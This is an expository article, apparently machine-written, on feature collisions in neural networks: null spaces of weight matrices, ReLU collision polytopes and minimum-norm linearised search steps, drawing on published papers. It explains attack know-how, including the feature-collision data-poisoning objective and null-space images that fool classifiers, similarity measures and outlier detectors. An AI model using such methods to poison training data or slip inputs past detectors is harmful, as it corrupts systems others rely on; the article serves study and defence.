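# Gradient-based collision search in differentiable neural networks

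## What is a near-collision, and why do networks have them?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using trained weights, applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The output of a chosen layer is called the features of the input at that layer, and the function $f$ from the network's input to those features is the feature map. Much software uses the features instead of the input. For instance, photo search can compare the features of two pictures instead of their pixels.

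Two inputs that plainly differ can have identical features. Li, Zhang and Malik call this a feature collision in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (2019). The word comes from hashing, where two files collide if they have the same hash value. If the network is smooth and its inputs are real numbers, the derivatives of $f$ determine which small input changes don't change the features. Gradient-based collision search uses those derivatives to find colliding pairs.

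Let $f$ map an input of $n$ numbers to $m$ features, and let $x_0$ be a reference input. A second input $x$ collides with $x_0$ if $x \neq x_0$ and $f(x) = f(x_0)$. The residual $r = f(x) - f(x_0)$ is the difference between their features, so a collision has $r = 0$. Computers round their arithmetic, and a search usually shrinks the residual without reaching zero. Most practical work therefore concerns near-collisions, which are pairs of clearly different inputs whose features differ by at most a stated tolerance $\delta$. That is, $\|r\| \le \delta$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is Euclidean length.

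The inputs must be "clearly different" because a continuous $f$ barely changes when one pixel changes by a millionth. If any two distinct inputs qualified, every input would have near-collision partners, and none would be of interest. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) doesn't need this condition because its inputs are whole numbers, which also changes the search itself. Two distinct inputs are then at least 1 apart, and any distinct pair with $\|r\| \le \delta$ counts. Real-valued inputs require either a minimum distance or some other way to decide whether two inputs are clearly different. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) assumes an "oracle", such as a person who labels images, and requires the two inputs to get different labels from it.

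The tolerance $\delta$ also needs a scale, since features have no natural unit. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) normalises feature distances because different networks produce feature vectors of different lengths and magnitudes. A sensible scale for $\delta$ is the distance between the features of ordinary inputs. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) accepted two images as close enough when their 2,048 features lay less than 3 units apart, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

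### An example with two inputs and one feature

For the function $f(u,v) = u^2 + v^2$, the reference input $x_0 = (3,4)$ has a single feature, 25. The level set of $x_0$, the set of all inputs that share its features, is the circle of radius 5 around the origin. Every other point on the circle, such as $(5,0)$ or $(-3,-4)$, collides with $x_0$.

The Jacobian $J$ is the $m$-by-$n$ matrix of partial derivatives of the features with respect to the inputs. Here it has one row, $(2u, 2v)$, which is $(6,8)$ at $x_0$. A small input change $\Delta$ changes the features by roughly $J\Delta$. The null space of $J$ is the set of $\Delta$ with $J\Delta = 0$. Here it consists of the multiples of $(4,-3)$, which are tangent to the circle at $x_0$. A step of length 0.1 in that direction takes the feature from 25 to 25.01, while a step of the same length in the direction $(6,8)$ takes it to 26.01, a change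 about a hundred times as large.

The Jacobian's singular values measure how strongly the features respond to small steps in different input directions. When $m \le n$, there are $m$ singular values, and they are the factors by which the Jacobian stretches $m$ mutually perpendicular input directions. With one feature, the only singular value is the length of the row $(6,8)$, which is 10. The predicted change for the step of length 0.1 along $(6,8)$ is therefore $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, close to the true change of 1.01. A small but nonzero singular value corresponds to a direction outside the null space in which the features hardly change.

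The extra 0.01 from the tangent step comes from the curvature of the circle. A tangent step of length $s$ changes the feature from 25 to $25 + s^2$, so the error is negligible for short steps but very large for long ones. At $s = 5$, the feature doubles. The null space describes the level set only very near the point where it was computed.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any smooth function with one output, the gradient is perpendicular to the level set, and that a level set on which the gradient never vanishes is a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Each further feature normally removes one more dimension. Around a point where all $m$ singular values are positive, the level set is a smooth surface of $n - m$ dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers.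 Mapping it to 2,048 features gives a compression ratio $n/m$ of about 73, and near such a point the images with exactly the same features form a surface of 148,480 dimensions.

### Fewer features than inputs

Any continuous network has collisions if its inputs are real numbers and outnumber its features, even if it isn't differentiable. To prove this for two inputs and one feature $f$, we can take any two points $p$ and $q on a circle in the input plane. If $f(p) = f(q)$, they collide. Otherwise, $f$ passes through every value between $f(p)$ and $f(q)$ along each of the two arcs joining them, so it takes the halfway value at a point on each arc, and those two points collide.

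In higher dimensions, *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses Brouwer's invariance of domain. Under this theorem of topology, a continuous one-to-one map from $n$-dimensional space to itself carries open sets to open sets, where an open set has room in all $n$ directions around each of its points. Suppose $f$ took $n$ real inputs to $m < n$ features and were one-to-one. Appending $n - m$ zeros to every output would then give a continuous one-to-one map from $n$ dimensions to $n$ dimensions, but all its values would lie in a flat $m$-dimensional slice with no room in the remaining directions. That contradicts the theorem, so $f$ cannot be one-to-one.

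This argument guarantees that some pair of inputs collides, but a particular $x_0$ may have no partner. In the example above, the origin is the only input whose feature is 0, and the Jacobian there is $(0,0)$. The argument also sets no minimum distance between the colliding inputs. A related result, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, shows that when $m < n$, every sphere in input space has a pair of opposite points with equal features. If the inputs can range over all of $n$-dimensional space, the sphere can be any size, so there are collisions as far apart as one likes. If every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1, the largest sphere that fits has diameter 1, which is the same distance as changing a single pixel value from 0 to 1. A change of that size spread over 150,528 values could well be invisible.

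So topology doesn't determine whether colliding inputs look different to a person, and finding out requires examining trained networks. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier for which colliding images that look different can be constructed without a search. Their network is invertible, meaning that it turns an image of $d$ numbers into $d$ outputs from which the image can be recovered exactly. Collisions arise only at the last step, where the classifier keeps one score per class and ignores the other outputs. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the resulting picture has all 1,000 scores of the first image but looks like the second.

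Having fewer features than inputs guarantees collisions, but other networks can have them too. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that a network whose output is as large as its input may still pass the data through a narrow layer in the middle. Activation functions can also cause collisions. The common ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero, so Li and colleagues get exact collisions, even in a wide layer, from inputs that differ only in how negative certain values are before the ReLU. Functions that flatten out, such as tanh, produce near-collisions in a similar way. For example, tanh of 3 and tanh of 6 differ by only 0.005.

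The condition that inputs be real numbers matters because a language model's prompt is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for standard models with random initial weights, different prompts have different final-token features with probability one, before and after training. The weight settings that make any two fixed prompts collide have zero volume, and so do the settings that make at least one of a finite number of prompt pairs collide. This argument doesn't extend to real-valued inputs, which form uncountably many pairs. If the same model receives arbitrary real vectors in place of its token vectors, at two or more positions, the input again has more dimensions than the final-token features, so collisions exist. They don't contradict the theorem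 because they aren't between two prompts made of vocabulary tokens. The theorem doesn't rule out near-collisions, although Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no pair of prompts within their threshold of $10^{-6}$.

### What happens in the layers after a collision

If the rest of the network is a function $g$, its output for an input $x$ is $g(f(x))$. When $f(x) = f(x_0)$, the function $g$ receives the same values for both inputs and returns the same output. An exact collision at one layer is therefore a collision at every later layer and in the final prediction. This requires the network to be deterministic when in use, with no random noise injected, and the chosen layer to carry everything that the later layers receive. If a shortcut connection takes earlier values around that layer, those values can still differ between the two inputs.

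Inputs with different features in an early layer may still have the same features in a later one. Jacobsen and colleagues define a set of indistinguishable inputs for each layer, for the class scores and for the predicted label, and these sets never shrink with depth. The set for a predicted label is very large and mostly uninteresting, since all correctly recognised dogs, for example, belong to the same one. Matching a whole feature vector is much stricter than matching a label.

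Near-collisions persist through later layers less reliably than exact collisions. If $g$ can stretch distances by a factor of up to $K$, a gap of $\delta$ may grow to $K\delta$, so a later layer may separate two inputs that were almost indistinguishable before it.

Collisions matter to anyone who relies on features, because a detector, an embedding (a feature vector that stands in for the input) or a similarity score gives colliding inputs the same result, whatever threshold its designer picks. Bogdanov and colleagues point to false negatives and planted false positives in sensitive systems. Some detectors flag an unfamiliar input because few training examples have features near its own. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that an unfamiliar input with the same features as a familiar one gets the same density score, so the detector lets it through. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*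 (2020) gives the example of deduplication software that wrongly merges an attacker's unrelated text with a victim's. Ozbulak and colleagues distorted images using null-space search, which exploits the weights of a single layer, and then scored them with LPIPS, an image-similarity measure computed from network features. LPIPS rated the original and distorted images as the same at every strength of distortion, although PSNR, a cruder measure computed from the pixels, detected the distortion.

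### Sensitivity and invariance

Most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail, concerns the opposite of a near-collision. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, a change too small for a person to care about produces a large change in the output, such as a switch from "panda" to "gibbon". In an invariance-based adversarial example, a large change in the input barely changes the output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both for classifiers. The sensitivity-based kind changes the network's label within a small distance of the original input, where the true label is assumed to stay the same. The invariance-based kind changes the true label but not the network's.

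An image can change its meaning without changing many pixels, so "a great deal" is ambiguous here. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and overly invariant networks still labelled it a 3. They also found that making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it overly invariant. For 87% of test images, one digit classifier was proven to give the correct answer and to keep that answer if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they made images that people read as a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images made by an automated method and 12% of those made by hand. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the classifier's answer would stay the same even where the correct answer changed.

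A near-collision that crosses a human label boundary is an invariance-based adversarial example at the level of features. Other near-collisions, such as pairs of meaningless noise patterns, don't cross one. The geometry from the circle example applies here too. Balasubramanian and colleagues observe that sensitivity attacks mostly move along the gradient, while changes that preserve the output start out perpendicular to it. Both kinds of direction exist at the same input, so a network can be oversensitive and overly invariant at once.

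### Two other uses of the word

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a network by slipping examples into its training set, and "feature collision" is the name of one such technique. Shafahi and colleagues start from a target image $t$, which they want the retrained network to misclassify, and a base image $b$ from the class they want it to land in. They then look for a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2 .$$

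The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target. The second keeps its pixels near the base image, so that a human labeller gives it the base label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. Training on the poison then tends to make the network assign the target to the base class too. The poison $p$ and target $t$ form a near-collision, but Li and colleagues note that the attack also requires the poison to resemble a particular second image, which collisions in general do not. The attack also depends on $f$ staying fixed. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a dog-or-fish classifier, a single poison was enough in each of 1,099 trials. When they retrained every layer of another network, the features shifted, and the poison's features moved back among those of the images it resembled.

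The remaining use concerns weights. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) defines a collision as two distinct sets of weights that produce the same labels for every item in a dataset. Its network has a single layer and computes $\varphi(Ax)$, where $A$ holds the data, $x$ holds the weights, and $\varphi$ is the activation function. In *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026), the same eight researchers keep the formula but use $A$ for the weights and $x$ for the input, so $\varphi(Ax) = \varphi(Ax')$ describes two inputs that collide.

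## When can a collision be read off the weights of one layer?

Some collisions need no iterative search because the weights of the first layer determine them. A typical first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a list of constants $b$ (the biases) and applies the activation function $\varphi$ to each entry. If $v$ lies in the null space of $W$, then $Wv = 0$ and

$$\varphi(W(x+v)+b) = \varphi(Wx+b).$$

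Every later layer then receives the same values for $x + v$ as for $x$. In the circle example, the null space of the Jacobian changed from point to point, and only short steps along it kept the feature nearly constant. Here the matrix $W$ is the same at every input, so $v$ can have any length and gives a collision at every $x$.

For a small example, let a layer have three inputs, two units and no biases:

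$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $x_0 = (4,1,3)$ gives $Wx_0 = (5,4)$. The null space of $W$ consists of the multiples of $(1,-1,1)$. Adding eight times this vector to $x_0$ gives $(12,-7,11)$, which $W$ also maps to $(5,4)$. We can split $x_0$ into $(2,-2,2)$, which lies in the null space, and $(2,3,1)$, which is perpendicular to it. The layer's output depends only on $(2,3,1)$.

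The dimension of the null space is $n$ minus the rank of $W$, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. A matrix with $m < n$ rows has rank at most $m$, so its null space has at least $n - m$ dimensions whatever the weights are.

Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, used this split to make images that look like one thing but have the features of another. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Its first layer maps 784 pixels to 32 units, so the null space has 752 dimensions, and most of what a person sees in a digit can lie inside it. They added the null-space part of one digit to the perpendicular part of another, which they dimmed to a fifth of its strength to keep the pixels in range. One such image looked like a 7, but the network classified it as a 2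 with 99.9% confidence because it had the first-layer features of the dimmed 2. On clothing images, a picture that looked like trousers was classified as a shirt with only 86.4% confidence, the same as for the dimmed shirt alone, as expected if the two collide.

Adding such images to the training set can't remove the null space. Any layer from 784 inputs to 32 units has a null space of at least 752 dimensions, and training can only change which directions it contains. In *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) propose measuring an input's null-space part separately and flagging inputs in which it is unusually large.

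### Null spaces in trained vision models

Ozbulak and colleagues turned this observation into a test for existing networks. Two inputs to a first layer can collide through its weights if and only if $W$ has rank below $n$. Their null-space search then uses a standard matrix decomposition to find a vector $v$ in the null space and forms $x_0 + \beta v$ for a chosen number $\beta$. If the result has to be a valid image, the permitted pixel range limits $\beta$.

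They examined 19 published networks that classify images, outline objects or locate them. In 15 of these, the first weight matrix had a null space of 1 to 576 dimensions. The table gives five of their results and the size of each matrix.

| Network | Inputs per patch | Units | Null-space dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 363 | 64 | 299 |
| ResNet-50 | 147 | 64 | 84 |
| VGG-16 | 27 | 64 | 0 |
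| DeiT-Tiny | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 768 | 13 |

For AlexNet and DeiT-Tiny, the null space has the minimum dimension that the matrix size allows. ResNet-50's null space has 84 dimensions, one more than the minimum. ViT-Base has as many units as inputs, so its size doesn't force it to have a null space, but it has one with 13 dimensions. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports only 2 dimensions for a ViT-Base with the same layer size. The two groups may have used different trained weights, or different cutoffs for counting a computed singular value as zero.

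The cutoff matters because large square matrices can easily be close to having a null space. A random square matrix almost never has one exactly, but Ozbulak and colleagues quote a theorem implying that its smallest singular value tends to shrink as the matrix grows. For a 768 by 768 matrix with standard normal entries, their formula gives a median smallest singular value of about 0.02, while the largest is about 55. Even a long step in the input direction with the smallest singular value then changes the layer's output very little, which gives a near-collision. Trained weights aren't random in this way, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

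Training a network to resist small perturbations doesn't shrink the null space much either. Ozbulak and colleagues found 83 null-space dimensions in ResNet-50 networks trained this way, against 84 in the ordinary one. Two 83-dimensional subspaces of a 147-dimensional space share at least $83 + 83 - 147 = 19$ dimensions, so any two of these networks have some null-space patch perturbations in common. The researchers found no basis vector that two ResNets shared and concluded that a perturbation made for one network can't be reused on another. But the same null space has many different bases, so comparing basis vectors doesn't settle the question.

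### Overlapping patches

The results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 need more care because both networks begin with a convolution, which applies the same weights to small patches of the image. Each patch in ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers, and the layer computes 64 features from it. Ozbulak and colleagues write the patches as the rows of an array and add a null-space vector to every row. This leaves all the features unchanged, but the new array may not correspond to any image. Neighbouring patches in ResNet-50 start only two pixels apart, so a typical pixel appears in about a dozen rows, and it must have the same new value in all of them for the array to correspond to an image.

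If every row receives the same vector $v$, the rows agree only if $v$ repeats every two pixels in both directions. That leaves 12 free numbers to satisfy 64 equations, which normally have no solution except zero. Using different vectors in different rows gives more freedom but still doesn't guarantee a nonzero solution. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the whole layer turns 150,528 inputs into 802,816 outputs, so its dimensions don't guarantee a nonzero null space.

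Li and Short reach a similar conclusion for small greyscale images. A single 3-by-3 filter, applied to a 28-by-28 image without padding, produces 676 outputs from 784 pixels, so its null space normally has 108 dimensions. A change to the image leaves the layer's output unchanged only if it lies in the null space of every filter. With six filters, they consider it unlikely that any nonzero change meets this condition. ResNet-50 could still have exact first-layer collisions between images, but the 84 dimensions in the table don't establish that.

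Vision transformers avoid this problem because they cut the image into patches that don't overlap. Liu and colleagues point out that the network applies the same linear map to each patch separately, so anyone can add a different null-space vector to each one. DeiT-Tiny cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches with 576 null-space dimensions each, so 112,896 of the 150,528 input dimensions have no effect on the network's output. The number depends on patch size, and Liu and colleagues found 2,304 null-space dimensions per patch for a ViT-Base with 32-by-32 patches but none for one with 8-by-8 patches.

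### What the null-space images showed

Ozbulak and colleagues made visibly distorted images for ViT-Base whose top five labels matched the original's. By choosing a different $\beta$ for each patch, they could distort one part of a picture and leave the rest intact. They also report that ResNet-50's prediction stayed the same as they doubled $\beta$ repeatedly from 8 to at least 2,048, by which point the noise had overwhelmed the picture. The ViT-Base images are the clearer demonstration because that model's patches don't overlap.

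The method can also generate more adversarial examples from an existing one, because adding a null-space vector to a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies gives another image with the same wrong output. A small enough $\beta$ keeps the total change within the attacker's original limit. Collisions can also make tools that explain predictions misleading. Grad-CAM, for example, draws a heat map of the image regions that contributed to a prediction, and it gives two colliding images the same map at every layer after the collision.

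Rounding turns these exact collisions into very close near-collisions. In their 2022 preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues wrote that the entries of $Wv$ for a computed null-space vector could be as large as $10^{-7}$ in single precision and $10^{-15}$ in double precision, and warned that later layers could amplify the error. The version published in 2026 includes a check on ResNet-50. Inputs built from the 84 computed vectors produced outputs no larger than about $1.5 \times 10^{-14}$ at any plotted layer.

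### With ReLU, colliding inputs form a polytope

Li and colleagues worked out exactly which inputs collide in a ReLU layer, whether or not $W$ has a null space. Their 2019 paper is the starting point for later work on feature collisions, including that of Ozbulak and colleagues. Let $w_i$ be the weights of unit $i$ and $b_i$ its bias, so that its value before the ReLU is $z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. We call a unit active at $x_0$ if $z_i(x_0) > 0$. An input $x$ has the same features as $x_0$ if and only if

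$$z_i(x) = z_i(x_0) \ \text{for every active unit}, \qquad z_i(x) \le 0 \ \text{for every inactive unit}.$$

Each equality removes at most one dimension, so if $m_+$ units are active, the equalities leave an affine subspace of at least $n - m_+$ dimensions. Each inequality either restricts this subspace to one side of a flat boundary or leaves it unchanged. The colliding inputs therefore form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, which may extend to infinity.

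In the example with three inputs and two units, the new reference input $x_0 = (4,1,-3)$ gives the values 5 and $-2$ before the ReLU, so its features are $(5,0)$. An input $(s,t,u)$ collides with $x_0$ if $s+t=5$ and $t+u \le 0$, which describes a half-plane. For instance, $(5,0,-1)$ collides with $x_0$, although their difference, $(1,-1,2)$, isn't in the null space of $W$. If the activation function were tanh, a collision would require $t+u=-2$ instead of $t+u \le 0$, and the colliding inputs would form only a line.

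Only active units impose equalities, so a layer with many more units than inputs can still have large sets of colliding inputs. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, studied an MNIST network with 3,500 units in its first layer. For test images that activated fewer than about 723 units, the set of colliding inputs was unbounded. Between 723 and 784 active units, only some sets were bounded. With 784 or more, they took the active units to determine the image. They found bounded sets only where the equalities restricted the image so tightly that any remaining changes were imperceptible.

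*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari et al., 2020) proves that a ReLU layer with $n$-dimensional input needs at least $2n$ units to prevent any two inputs from colliding. The reason is simplest in a layer without biases, where a unit that is active at $x$ is inactive at $-x$. The two inputs therefore share no active units, and each needs at least $n$ active units to rule out collisions nearby. Large layers with random normal weights need more, somewhere between $3.4n$ and $10.5n$ units.

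### Searching the polytope

At the first layer, the conditions for a ReLU collision are linear in the pixels, so a linear program can find colliding inputs without repeated approximation. Behrmann and colleagues did this for a network with 100 units in its first layer. They chose a handwritten 3 that activated few units, and a second image $c$ of another digit. Among images $x$ that collided with the 3 and had pixel values between 0 and 1, they maximised $c \cdot x$, which favours images that resemble $c$. The results included a recognisable 6 and a recognisable 4 with the same first-layer features as the 3. This is strong evidence that collisions can matter, because the images are valid, people can tell them apart, and their features match to within rounding error.

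Li and colleagues wanted collisions at deeper layers too, where the conditions are no longer linear in the pixels. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most quickly reduces a quantity called the loss. If the loss measured only the difference between features after the ReLU, its gradient would vanish as soon as the input entered the polytope, and the search would usually stop near the boundary. They therefore worked with the values before the ReLU. For a chosen inactive unit $i$, they minimised

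$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{j\ \text{active}} \big(z_j(x)-z_j(x_0)\big)^2 \;+\; \gamma\Big(z_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i,\ j\ \text{inactive}} |z_j(x)|\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights that balance the two parts. The first part enforces the equalities. The second makes unit $i$ as negative as possible while holding the other inactive units near zero, which moves the input towards a corner of the polytope. Choosing a different unit $i$ leads to a different corner. Because a polytope is convex, any weighted average of its corners also lies inside it.

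The first test used an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units and an image of a 7 as the target. Starting from the 7 itself, the search found five corners that still looked like 7s but were harder to read. Starting from another digit, it found five images that clearly weren't 7s. In each case, the network classified all 2,000 random weighted averages of the five images as 7s with a confidence of 1.0.

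Li and colleagues then matched features at the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. Again the network assigned all 2,000 averages to the target's class, with confidences between 0.963 and 0.996. The corners were 12–24% as far apart as ordinary ImageNet images, but people could hardly tell them apart because the differences were mostly fine detail. To get more visible differences, they restricted the search to blends of 32-by-32-pixel patches retrieved from a stock of about 37 million. Starting from a photograph of a church and using a cleaver as the target, they found corners that differed visibly, and the network classified all 2,000 averages as a cleaver.

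However, its average confidence was 0.800 for these blends and 0.999 for the target image. Exact collisions would have left the confidence unchanged, so at least some of the blends were only approximate matches. Labels and confidences are also weaker evidence of a collision than a small residual at the chosen layer. The convexity argument is limited too, because the polytope at a deep layer consists of activations entering that layer, not images. Averaging two images doesn't generally average their activations, so the theory didn't guarantee that the 2,000 averages for VGG-16 would keep the target's class.

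### Smooth activations and later layers

Activation functions like tanh never give the same output for two different values, so a collision requires each unit's pre-activation to be equal for both inputs, and the ReLU inequalities disappear. Puthawala and colleagues note that if $W$ and the activation function are both one-to-one, so is the whole layer. Exact collisions at a first layer with tanh therefore require $W$ to have a nontrivial null space. Some smooth activation functions aren't one-to-one, such as GELU, which is common in transformers. It dips below zero and rises back towards it as its input becomes more negative, so two different negative values can give the same output. But at most two values can give the same GELU output, whereas ReLU gives zero for every value from zero down.

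If the first layer has no collisions, we can look for a null space further on. VGG-16 has none in its first weight matrix, but Ozbulak and colleagues found null spaces in 93% of its weight matrices. Let $h(x)$ be the activations that enter a later layer with weight matrix $W_2$, and let $W_2 v = 0$. The activations $h(x_0)$ and $h(x_0) + v$ then lead to the same features. To turn this into a collision between inputs, we need an $x$ that satisfies

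$$h(x) = h(x_0) + v.$$

This equation is nonlinear, and it may have no solution for any nonzero $v$ in the null space. Consider a network with a single input $u$ whose first layer computes $\tanh u$ and $\tanh 2u$, and whose second layer adds them. The second layer's matrix is $(1,1)$, and its null space consists of the multiples of $(1,-1)$. A collision would require one activation to rise while the other falls by the same amount, but both strictly increase with $u$, so no two distinct inputs collide.

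This example contradicts Ozbulak and colleagues' claim in their 2022 preprint that collisions are inevitable in any network with a weight matrix that has fewer outputs than inputs. The published version limits this claim to the first weight matrix. For later layers, they give a sufficient condition: the earlier layers must be able to produce all activations close enough to $h(x_0)$. Adding a short enough $v$ then always gives activations that some input produces. But if the layer before $W_2$ has more units than the network has inputs, smooth earlier layers can't meet this condition at any point, because they can produce only a thin, curved subset of the possible activations. With ReLU, a single inactive unit violates the condition, because its activation is zero and can't go lower.

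Even if a suitable input exists, we still have to find it. Liu and colleagues did a similar search in the later layers of vision transformers, using gradient descent to find a vector that barely changes the network's output when added to the patch embeddings. Their loss included a term that rewards length, to keep the vector from shrinking to zero. They looked for one vector that works across a set of images, which is a stricter requirement than a collision with a single $x_0$. For a single reference input, we can treat the layers up to the chosen one as one function $f$ and try to solve $f(x) = f(x_0)$ directly. The Jacobian of $f$ then replaces $W$ in a linearised step, but it has to be recomputed as $x$ moves.

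## How does one linearised step work?

Suppose that $x$ is clearly different from $x_0$ but has different features as well. To make the two collide, we need an input change $d$ with $f(x+d) = f(x_0)$. A deep network gives us no direct way to solve this equation, so we replace $f$ with its linear approximation at $x$:

$$f(x+d) \approx f(x) + Jd.$$

Subtracting $f(x_0)$ from both sides shows that the step changes the residual from $r$ to about $r + Jd$. The predicted residual is zero if

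$$Jd = -r.$$

These are $m$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. If $J$ has rank $m$, they have a solution for every $r$. Adding a vector from the null space of $J$ to one solution gives another, so the solutions form an affine subspace of dimension $n$ minus the rank of $J$. In the earlier example of a colour image with 2,048 features, this subspace has 148,480 dimensions if $J$ has rank $m$. The corresponding points $x+d$ form a flat approximation to the level set of $x_0$, based on the derivatives at $x$.

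### The shortest solution

We can split any $d$ into $J^\top y + t$, where $Jt = 0$. The two parts are perpendicular because $(J^\top y)\cdot t = y \cdot (Jt) = 0$. The part $t$ makes the step longer but has no effect on $Jd$, so the shortest solution has $t = 0$. Substituting $d = J^\top y$ into $Jd = -r$ gives $JJ^\top y = -r$. If $J$ has rank $m$, the $m$-by-$m$ matrix $JJ^\top$ is invertible, and the minimum-norm step is

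$$d = -J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} r.$$

This step projects $x$ orthogonally onto the affine subspace. Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, prove that for a linear function with full row rank, the step is exactly the orthogonal projection onto the level set. They applied it to networks with one or two outputs, repeating it 10 to 20 times to bring each point to a level set. The step is much older than deep learning. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, credit Ben-Israel with writing it out explicitly, and *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010) describes the repeated step as the classical Normal Flow Algorithm.

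With one feature, $J$ is a single row and the formula becomes $d = -r J^\top / \|J\|^2$. Atzmon and colleagues point out that DeepFool, a method for finding adversarial examples, uses the same formula to reach the boundary between two classes.

If $J$ has rank below $m$, then $JJ^\top$ has no inverse and $Jd = -r$ may have no solution. A substitute for the inverse, called the pseudoinverse, still gives the shortest step that brings the predicted residual as close to zero as possible. Rounding makes the rank hard to determine, and the method in *A doubly relaxed minimal-norm Gauss-Newton method for underdetermined nonlinear least-squares problems* (Pes and Rodriguez, 2021) re-estimates it as the iterations proceed.

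There are two reasons to prefer the shortest solution. The linear approximation holds only near $x$, so a longer step is usually riskier. A short step also limits how much of the difference from $x_0$ we lose, because

$$\|x + d - x_0\| \ge \|x - x_0\| - \|d\|.$$

The shortest solution, the minimum-norm step, gives the best guarantee of this kind. Some longer solutions end up further from $x_0$, but only if their null-space part points in the right direction. The minimum-norm step has no null-space part, so it preserves the part of $x - x_0$ that lies in the null space of $J$. If $f$ were linear, the step would remove the rest of $x - x_0$, leaving $x$ at $x_0$ plus a null-space vector, as in the images that Li and Short built from two digits.

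### A worked example

Let $f(u,v) = \tanh u + \tanh 2v$, with reference input $x_0 = (0,0)$ and starting point $x = (1, 0.2)$. The reference has feature 0, so the residual at the start is

$$r = \tanh 1 + \tanh 0.4 = 0.7616 + 0.3799 = 1.1415.$$

The derivative of $\tanh z$ is $1 - \tanh^2 z$, and the factor 2 in $\tanh 2v$ doubles the second entry of the Jacobian:

$$J = \big(1 - 0.7616^2,\; 2(1 - 0.3799^2)\big) = (0.4200,\; 1.7113).$$

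Then $JJ^\top = 0.4200^2 + 1.7113^2 = 3.1049$, and $r/(JJ^\top) = 0.3677$. The step is

$$d = -0.3677 \times (0.4200,\; 1.7113) = (-0.1544,\; -0.6292),$$

which takes $x$ to $(0.8456, -0.4292)$. The new residual is $\tanh 0.8456 - \tanh 0.8584 = 0.6888 - 0.6954 = -0.0066$, so one step has removed more than 99% of the gap. The distance from $x_0$ has fallen only from 1.020 to 0.948. The null-space part of $x - x_0$ has length 0.924 before and after the step.

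Other solutions of $Jd = -r$ do less well here. Changing only $v$, by $-0.667$, leaves a residual of 0.029, and changing only $u$, by $-2.718$, leaves $-0.558$. The linear approximation predicts a residual of zero in both cases, but the second step is more than four times as long as the minimum-norm step.

Which step is shortest also depends on how we measure length. Polyak and Tremba show that linear programs can find the step with the smallest sum of absolute changes or the one with the smallest maximum change. In this example, the first changes only $v$, and the second lowers both inputs by 0.536. For images, the first tends to concentrate the change in a few pixel values, while the second spreads it thinly.

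We can also add a null-space vector on purpose to move further from $x_0$. To get one, we take any vector $w$ and subtract the part that affects the features:

$$t = w - J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} J w.$$

*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies this projection to a network's weights to vary them without changing the fit to the training data. In our example, if we take the minimum-norm step and add a null-space vector of length 0.2 pointing away from $x_0$, we get $(1.040, -0.477)$. The distance from $x_0$ is now 1.144, more than at the start, but the residual is 0.036 instead of $-0.007$.

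The tiny residual after the minimum-norm step is partly luck. As $v$ falls from 0.2 to $-0.429$, the slope of $\tanh 2v$ rises from 1.711 to 2 and then drops to 1.033, but its average over the step is 1.709, almost exactly the slope at the start. The result is very different from $(2,1)$, where both tanh functions are nearly flat. The residual there is 1.928 and $J = (0.071, 0.141)$, so the formula gives a step of length 12.2. That step ends at $(-3.46, -9.92)$ with a residual of $-1.998$, slightly larger in size than before.

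### Gradient descent, minimum-norm and regularised steps

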